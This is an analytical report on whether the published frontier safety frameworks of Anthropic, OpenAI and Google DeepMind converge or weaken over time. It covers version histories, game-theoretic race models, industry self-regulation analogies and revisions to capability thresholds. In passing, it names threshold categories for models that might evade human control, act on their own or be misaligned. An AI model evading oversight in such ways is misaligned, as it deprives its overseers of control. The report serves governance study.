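# Do the published safety frameworks of rival AI labs converge, diverge or ratchet?

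## What a safety framework is, and what competition could do to it

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company names the abilities that would make one of its models dangerous and states what it will do if a model acquires them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The frameworks cover catastrophic harms, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on a country's power supply.

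Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework (PF) in December 2023. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

The companies are also direct competitors. A safeguard that delays a release or blocks some uses of a model costs a company money, which gives rivals without that safeguard an advantage. But a reputation for carelessness also hurts a company. Competition could therefore weaken the frameworks or strengthen them. The companies publish dated versions, so outsiders can track at least the changes to the text.

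### The if-then structure

Every safety framework is based on a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further. OpenAI's current rules on biological weapons are a simple example of how this works.

1. **Name the ability.** In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could open new ones. For biology, according to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison written for the site AISafety.info, a High model could help a non-expert make a known weapon. A Critical model could help experts develop a new pathogen able to cause a pandemic. A described level of this sort is a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's term is Critical Capability Level.
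2. **Test for it.** OpenAI runs automated tests that give a rough indication of whether a model has crossed the line. A high score leads to a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous help out of the model. The biology tests follow the making of a weapon from the first idea to its release, and also check whether the model can use tools, for instance to order precursor materials online.
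3. **Apply the safeguards.** If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. Deployment safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, and limiting some functions to trusted users. Security safeguards protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who has them can run the model without any of the company's controls. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.
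4. **Decide.** A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision.

If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to wait, and a promise to do so is a pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures.

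*All the labs AI safety plans* describes the 2025 editions of the three frameworks as having similar "bones". All three companies tested for dangerous capabilities during development and worried about roughly the same areas: biological threats, cyberattacks and AI that can do AI research by itself. They paid more attention to people misusing a model than to a model pursuing aims of its own. The details differed more. Anthropic, for example, had no settled threshold for cyberattacks and was still deciding how to treat them.

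Frameworks with the same structure can differ greatly in strictness. A company can keep all four steps and still weaken its framework by raising the threshold, testing less often, describing the safeguards more vaguely or leaving more to the judgement of executives. It can also strengthen the framework by making the opposite changes.

### The versions so far

Most of the dates below come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog that goes back to 2023, and Google DeepMind lists its versions on its safety page. The two OpenAI dates appear in OpenAI (2023) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

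| Date | Company | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | RSP 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | PF (beta) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | FSF 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | RSP 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | FSF 2.0 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | First versions (xAI's as a draft) |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | PF version 2 |
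| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | FSF 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.0 |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.1 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | FSF 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.4 |

When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, RSP 3.4 was still the newest version listed. Google DeepMind's list ended with FSF 3.1 in July 2026.

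OpenAI's position is less settled. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the PF to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way. In November, OpenAI was still using the High and Critical thresholds to classify its new GPT-6.2 models, as shown by passages from its safety report quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

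The number of versions a lab has published is a poor guide to how much its framework has changed. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its RSP, five of them between February and July 2026. RSP 3.0 was a complete rewrite, but 2.2 amended a single footnote, and Anthropic calls the changes in 3.1 mostly clarifications.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, days after Google DeepMind published its first framework, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories included the three companies above as well as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They also included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February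 2025.

The signatories also agreed on what such a framework should contain. A company would:

- assess the risks of its models across their whole life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain how it would find and apply measures to stay within those thresholds;
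- describe what it would do if a model reached them and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all.

Other clauses covered internal responsibility and openness towards governments and the public. Companies could withhold information if publishing it would raise the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

The Seoul pledge largely explains why so many frameworks appeared and why they look alike. Before Seoul, three companies had a framework. The pledge gave the others a template and a deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, showed twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. Besides the original three, they were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. If one of these later frameworks contains thresholds, tests and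 a rule for stopping, the company may have borrowed them from Anthropic, but it may equally have followed the Seoul pledge.

The pledge was voluntary, and it let each company decide where to set its thresholds, which tests to trust and when a safeguard is good enough. Long after the deadline for publishing a framework, METR named six signatories that still had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

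California and the European Union have since added legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) meets them in a separate Frontier Governance Framework and keeps the PF as the foundation. Anthropic also addresses such laws in separate documents. The voluntary frameworks therefore remain the best record of what these two companies choose to promise.

### Convergence, divergence and ratchets

Frameworks converge when different companies' requirements become more alike, and diverge when they become less alike. A ratchet is a series of revisions to one framework that all move in the same direction and are not later reversed. An upward ratchet makes the requirements stricter, and a downward ratchet makes them looser.

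Whether frameworks converge is a separate question from whether they improve. They can grow more alike because every company tightens its rules, because every company loosens them, or because the strictest company lowers its standards to match the rest.

The terms "race to the top" and "race to the bottom" also imply a cause. In a race to the top, one company's good practice puts pressure on its rivals to match it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he hopes to start such a race. In a race to the bottom, each company drops protections because it fears losing ground to rivals that have fewer.

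Companies have written both kinds of pressure into their frameworks. Anthropic now promises "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard when it could do so at similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. OpenAI's competitor clause lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The presence of such a clause is not evidence that a company has acted on it.

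A single revision can also push rivals in either direction. After Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, expressed hope that other companies would adopt the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its own models. It also warned that rivals might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

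The table sets out the evidence that would count in favour of each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | In the wording | In the timing | In conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Several frameworks share the same thresholds, safeguards and exceptions | A clause appears at one company and then at others, or at many companies around a common deadline | Companies run similar tests and protect similar models in similar ways |
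| Divergence | One company covers a danger, or allows itself an exception, that its rivals do not | A revision by one company brings no matching revision elsewhere | Models of similar ability reach the public with very different safeguards |
| Upward ratchet | Thresholds fall, safeguards become more definite, exceptions disappear | Stricter clauses survive later revisions, including those made when a model is close to a threshold | A company delays a model or accepts other costs to meet its own text |
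| Downward ratchet | Thresholds rise, safeguards become vaguer, discretion grows | Clauses loosen shortly before they would bind, or soon after a rival loosens, and no later version restores them | A company releases a model that its earlier rules would have held back |

The timing of changes is most useful for working out their causes, but it can mislead. Google DeepMind published FSF 2.0 in the week before the Paris summit, when Meta and others were publishing their first frameworks. The shared deadline is enough to explain why these came out together. RSP 2.1 and PF version 2 were published two weeks apart, which is very little time to read a rival's policy, redraft one's own and get it approved. All the companies were also watching models improve at about the same speed, so two of them could make the same change around the same time without either looking at the other's framework.

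### Why the direction is hard to measure

Most substantial revisions tighten some clauses and loosen others. RSP 2.0, which Anthropic published in October 2024, is a clear example. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development, introduced written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and brought outside experts into its assessments. But it downgraded the threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help, so that reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation instead of triggering stronger safeguards. It also allowed six months of accumulated improvements before a new full assessment, up from three.

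That last change can be read as strengthening or weakening the policy, and the policy's text does not settle which. In the first-year review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that its staff found the short interval led to rushed work. On this account, the longer interval allowed better tests. It also meant that a model could improve for twice as long before anyone had to examine it fully.

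PF version 2 is just as mixed. OpenAI added dedicated reports on whether its safeguards work, moved persuasion from the framework to other policies, and introduced the competitor clause. RSP 3.4, a much smaller revision, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted the public version of a Risk Report. It also narrows the group that must receive the complete text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Adding up such changes requires judging how much each one matters, and reasonable people will disagree.

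A framework can also become vaguer. The first RSP contained specific figures, including a sixfold safety margin between a model's current abilities and a capability threshold, and the share of computing power to spend on drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic replaced these with general requirements in 2024, arguing that particular methods go out of date. General requirements are much harder for outsiders to check than specific figures, though Anthropic's argument has force in a field that moves this quickly.

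The length of a framework is also a poor measure of how much a lab has committed to. Since version 3.0, the RSP has included a table with Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the other. For models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests that the industry adopt security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by the research institute RAND. For itself, it plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A count of the safeguards in the document would therefore include some that Anthropic has expressly declined to promise.

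A better-organised framework can have the same weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, praises the more sensible structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

The companies' own summaries can leave out a change, so a comparison that relies on them can miss it. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus after dropping a 2023 promise about preparing for the next, more dangerous class of models. Anthropic's version history page did not highlight the change, but it linked to a redline, a copy of the policy with every alteration marked, in which Anthropic had discussed it.

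## What theory and other industries lead us to expect

A framework's wording shows what a company changed, but rarely why. We can get some idea of what to expect from theoretical models of how competition affects caution, and from measurements of how firms in other dangerous industries behaved after signing voluntary safety codes.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. The model has these parts:

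- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which falls at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is high, skill mostly decides the race. If µ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

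The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so every precaution a team takes reduces its lead. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

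In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1-in-n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If this value exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

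If µ = 2 and e = 1, then with two teams s = 2/2 = 1, and no team skimps on safety. With five equally hostile teams, s = 2/5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Each team now has a smaller chance of winning at its current safety level, so it loses less by making its own AI riskier.

The table applies the formulas to other cases, keeping µ at 2. The percentages are the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
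|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

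In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are more dangerous when they know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a close rival gives up safety to stay ahead. The researchers call the result a "persistent ratchet effect", in which teams reduce their precautions a little at a time in response to one another.

This finding poses a problem for safety frameworks, which encourage companies to test their AI models' capabilities and often to publish the results. But it comes from a theoretical model in which teams choose once and cannot make promises. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on AI competition, summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. In that model, according to the paper, a high risk rules out racing,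 and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Openness may therefore help when companies can respond to what they learn.

The results also depend on who suffers from a disaster. In the *To regulate or not* (2019) model, teams that ignore safety procedures move faster and save money, but if a disaster happens, only the unsafe team loses its gains. This gives a careless company a selfish reason to improve. The assumption that only the unsafe team loses fits a scandal that drives away one company's customers much better than it fits an engineered epidemic.

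### Two companies that would both rather wait

Companies may also want to be careful but fear being the only one that is. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Suppose companies A and B each have a dangerous model and can either wait for safeguards or release it now. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and A's are listed first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
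| **A releases** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both wait. But if B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Joint waiting and joint release are therefore both stable. With these payoffs, A should wait only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to wait.

Suppose A promises to wait whatever B does. If B fully believed this, B would wait too, because waiting would earn it 4 rather than 3. But A can change its promise, and B knows that A would gain by doing so if it came to expect B to release. B can therefore rely on the promise only to the extent that it thinks A expects B to wait.

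A cannot be sure of B's payoffs either. If releasing alone is worth 5 to B instead of 3, B will release even when B is sure that A will wait. B then has the incentives of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, and A gets 0 if it keeps an unconditional promise to wait. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in 2026 is consistent with a fear of being cautious alone, though the game cannot establish the company's motives.

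A can instead make a conditional promise to wait for as long as B waits and to release if B does. If A can respond quickly, B gets the payoff of 5 from releasing alone only briefly, so its realistic choice is between 4 from joint waiting and 2 from joint release. A competitor clause contains only the permission to relax, so it does little to hold rivals back unless the company also keeps its stricter rules while they behave well.

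A conditional promise also depends on A knowing what B is doing. Suppose A needs to be two-thirds sure that B is waiting before it waits too, but is only 60% sure. An inspector then checks B. The inspector always clears a company that is waiting, but also wrongly clears one in five that are preparing a release. If the inspector clears B, A's confidence rises to 88% and A should wait. If the inspector wrongly clears four in five, a clean result raises A's confidence only to 65%, which is still too low. A weak check can therefore fail to change what either company does. An inspector who wrongly reports that a company is preparing a release could do worse, by setting off a release that neither company wanted. The 2026 proposals for shared limits on AI development face the same verification problem.

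### Three routes to similar policies

Companies also adopt similar rules for reasons other than competition. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of a 1983 paper) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike: coercion, imitation and shared professional norms.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* gives an example from early research on WNET, a public television station in New York. The station depended on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, so it had a reason to conform and avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Professional staff also carried habits with them when they changed employers.

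Each process should leave a different trace in safety frameworks. The traces below are inferences from the theory.

| Route | How it works | Likely trace in the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A government, funder or major customer demands something | Many companies add a clause around one deadline, often in the language of the law or pledge, and do little beyond what it requires |
| Imitation | A company unsure what to do copies one that seems to know | A clause appears at one company and later at others, perhaps with the same unusual wording or the same odd omission |
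| Professional norms | Staff share training, advisers and former employers | Companies use the same technical terms, tests and outside experts, with no obvious leader and no common deadline |

DiMaggio and Powell linked these processes to conditions such as dependence on others for resources, uncertainty about technology and the growth of professions. Frontier AI has plenty of technical uncertainty, so imitation is plausible. The processes can also overlap, and may have done so among the later signatories of the Seoul pledge.

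None of these routes guarantees that companies with similar documents behave similarly. The chemical industry is a good test, because researchers could compare its voluntary code with what its factories released.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The US chemical industry's reputation was already falling, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

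The codes specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to work on reducing waste but chose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), it had never expelled one for failing to meet the code.

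King and Lenox examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using emissions that plants had to report to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect from its size and branch of the industry. Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members on this relative measure.

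The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress. But after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggested that membership could act as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike.

Their evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is stronger than their evidence that it did harm. The slower relative improvement was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that few plants changed their membership status, which made that test imprecise. Companies that found pollution hard to reduce might also have been the ones that chose to join.

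Companies that join the programme may differ from those that don't, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used pressures on a firm's other plants to isolate the effect of membership. For example, local politics in New Jersey might push a company to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member without directly changing pollution there. The published version of the study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

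The evidence on accidents is more favourable. By one estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year over the same period, and a more cautious method gives 0.66. The difference between accidents and pollution may arise because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary code works best where a company has its own reasons to be careful.

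The trade association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. An outside audit may achieve little if a company can pass it without reducing the harm.

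### INPO, a code with inspectors

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities created something much more intrusive, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the US commission report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors.

INPO inspected every site at least once every two years, sending a team of about 20 people, including staff from other utilities, for two weeks. It graded each site from 1 (best) to 5 and revealed all the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. The industry's insurer charged lower premiums for sites with top grades.

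The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how this pressure could build. INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems there in 1984, including employees asleep at work, and INPO kept pressing the owner, Philadelphia Electric. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

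GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. It found that the NRC carried out its own inspections and that NRC inspectors could read INPO's evaluations. The evaluations were not public, and INPO argued that publishing them would make utilities less candid.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
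|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Each company assessed itself | Teams of permanent staff and people from other utilities |
| Cost of poor performance | Embarrassment among peers; no expulsions | Low grades before all the chief executives, higher premiums, pressure to shut down |
| Government's role | Separate environmental laws, but no regulator enforcing the code | A regulator with its own inspectors and the power to close plants |

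*Changing Business as Usual* reports fewer emergency shutdowns and less radiation exposure since the 1980s, and credits INPO with part of the improvement. It is hard to say how much, because every utility belonged to INPO and researchers had no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say this problem is common when nearly every firm in an industry joins a programme at the same time.

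Another difference, King and Lenox noted, was that regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a company had less to gain by neglecting safety. New entrants may be harder to bring into an industry safety scheme. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one startup said it was too early to commit fully.

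### How far the comparisons reach

AI labs resemble both industries in some ways. Like nuclear operators, the leading labs are few, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete for customers much more directly than American utilities did, and new companies can enter the market. INPO's inspectors also dealt with a technology whose failures engineers had studied for decades, while AI labs must plan for abilities their models do not yet have.

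The race model assumes one finish line and one winner, but AI labs release one system after another, and several labs can make money at once. In the race model, precautions only slow a team down, whereas real customers may pay more for a system they can trust. Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry, so the race model can show which changes would increase the danger but not how large the danger is.

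The assurance game has a similar weakness. A lab that loosens its framework because it fears being cautious alone could publish the same revision, with the same explanation, as a lab that would have loosened its framework even if every rival had waited. Readers could not tell from the text alone which game the labs were playing.

The chemical studies were possible because American law required factories to report their toxic emissions. Researchers have no comparable measure of catastrophic risk for AI models. Catastrophes are also rare, so a lab with poor safeguards could go for years without a visible disaster, just like a lab that followed its framework carefully.

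## Capability thresholds: how the definitions changed

If a company changes a threshold from "can help a biology graduate make a known pathogen" to "can help a biology graduate make a new one", its written safeguards stay the same, but a model must be far more capable before the company has to apply them.

A revision lowers a threshold if a less capable model would now cross it, and raises it if only a more capable model would. Companies often replace one measure of capability with another, and then readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether the threshold rose or fell.

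### From levels to thresholds

The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. GovAI explains that each level came with the precautions needed to keep the risk acceptable. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting on its own, though these are different dangers and a model can pose one without the other.

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept "ASL" as the name for a set of safeguards and listed the abilities that trigger them separately, as capability thresholds, so that each ability could require its own safeguards. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the change, named two thresholds: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and independent AI research. The old level and the new thresholds measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether the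 change made the policy stricter or looser.

Anthropic also changed how it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. In principle, this catches a model whose status is uncertain sooner, but it also removed the fixed tests that outsiders could have held the company to. In RSP 3.4, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide.

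OpenAI began with four levels of risk (low, medium, high and critical) but kept only high and critical in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, saying the lower levels played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, accepts that the lower levels may have triggered nothing, but argues that they helped people compare models on a common scale. Dropping them did not delay any safeguard, but it removed one way for readers to see that a model was approaching the high level.

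By contrast, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, added Tracked Capability Levels beneath its Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches a Tracked level when it could cause "significant" harm and a Critical level when it could cause "severe" harm. Google has set Tracked levels for CBRN weapons and for models that might evade human control, so a model now triggers a response sooner in those two areas.

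Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not rely on a test score alone to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Google, for instance, sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each Critical Capability Level and examines a model more closely when it reaches one.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The three frameworks are most alike on biological weapons. Each company sets a threshold for models that give people with modest skills or resources serious help towards a weapon. Anthropic describes these people as having a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's "novice" also has a basic technical background, but in a relevant field. Google describes them by their resources instead, as "low to medium resourced actors".

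The companies also have to decide what the help is compared with. If the comparison is with whatever tools exist today, the threshold recedes as AI improves, because each new model adds only a little to the last. All three have guarded against this to some extent:

- OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021.
- Google compares its models with a world without generative AI.
- Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, compares its models with the best AI of 2023.

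OpenAI has tightened its comparison. In the 2023 framework, it compared its models with "existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines, a phrase that a company could in time have stretched to include other chatbots. The baseline now has a fixed date, which prevents this, so a model should cross the threshold sooner than it would against a moving baseline.

The frameworks are much less precise about the size of the harm. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Google's glossary gives no number for "severe" or "significant". Anthropic requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages" for known weapons, and for new ones it sets the threshold at events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

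Anthropic's RSP 2.1 added a second, higher threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and left the lower threshold unchanged.

Anthropic has since changed this second threshold. By early 2026 it covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company terms. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to creating new weapons. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model meets the threshold if it lets this team design, produce and spread a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

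The new wording on the kind of help required moves the threshold later, because a model could save a team months of work and the team could still need the specialist. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. The new wording does describe the danger more exactly, but it also gives the company more ways to argue that a strong model falls short of the threshold, since failing at one stage, such as dispersal, may be enough.

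The current RSP thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, while the 2024 and 2025 versions also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. A model that was dangerous only in the last two fields would no longer cross a weapons threshold.

**OpenAI's two levels.** PF version 2 removed one route to each level.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or helps anyone with basic training create a CBRN threat | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Later for help to experts; little change for novices |
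| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone at all create a known one, or completes the whole production process through laboratory equipment | The first and third routes only | Later for help to untrained people, which now counts as High |

OpenAI's 2023 definition of High covered even weak new threats, because the company saw them as early signs of worse ones. Under the current text, a model that helps an expert make a mildly dangerous new biological or chemical agent, but does little for novices, reaches neither High nor Critical.

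Google's first Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), in 2024, had one level for enabling an amateur to develop a known biological threat and another for enabling an expert to develop a new one. The current framework has a single Critical level, for help to low- and medium-resourced actors in "reference scenarios" that would add severe expected harm. A model that mainly helped well-funded experts would therefore cross the threshold later than in 2024, or not at all. It is unclear whether a model that helped amateurs would cross it sooner or later, because the framework does not set out the reference scenarios. However, the new Tracked level for CBRN weapons covers some weaker models sooner.

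### Cyberattack

RSP 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking ability alone, at any level, would not cross any of them. Anthropic points to its usage policy and other work for dangers outside the RSP, but those do not define a capability level that readers can hold the company to.

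OpenAI has had a cyber threshold from the start and has since changed it so that models reach it sooner. In 2023, OpenAI rated a model High if, without human help, it could develop high-value exploits against "hardened" targets. An exploit is a way to use a software flaw to break into a system, and a hardened target is one that its owners have taken care to protect. A model could also reach High if, given a detailed plan, it could carry out such an attack from start to finish.

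The 2025 wording refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which are both easier criteria to meet. OpenAI now describes High as removing bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, so a model can qualify by automating many ordinary break-ins without finding rare vulnerabilities.

The change to Critical mattered more. The 2023 text required a model to develop zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, "across all software projects". Hardly any model could do that if the phrase is taken literally. The 2025 text requires them only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model would reach the threshold sooner. A second route to Critical, in which the model devises and carries out new attack strategies from only a high-level goal, hardly changed.

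OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model met the Critical threshold because it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. That description matches the 2025 wording. The first route in the 2023 text required "all" such systems rather than "many", so OpenAI could have argued that Astra did not meet the threshold by that route.

Google started with two cyber levels and now has one. The 2024 framework had one level for fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations and another for enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated attacks. A model now reaches the Critical level if it helps with "high impact" attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Automating attacks on weak targets was enough to reach the old threshold, so the current one is harder to reach by that route. In version 3.1, Google added a Tracked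 level for CBRN weapons but not for cyberattacks.

### Automated AI research

A model that can do AI research could speed up the creation of more dangerous models until testing and safeguards no longer keep pace. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for this capability, and each has rewritten it more than once or in large part. Some versions are based on whether the model can replace a worker, and others on whether it changes the speed of AI progress.

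Anthropic's RSP 2.0 introduced a threshold for models that could do complex AI research independently. In version 2.1, Anthropic split it in two. A model would cross the lower threshold when it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one when it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic describes this in the changelog as separating existing thresholds, so it isn't clear that the split changed how capable a model must be to reach the first one.

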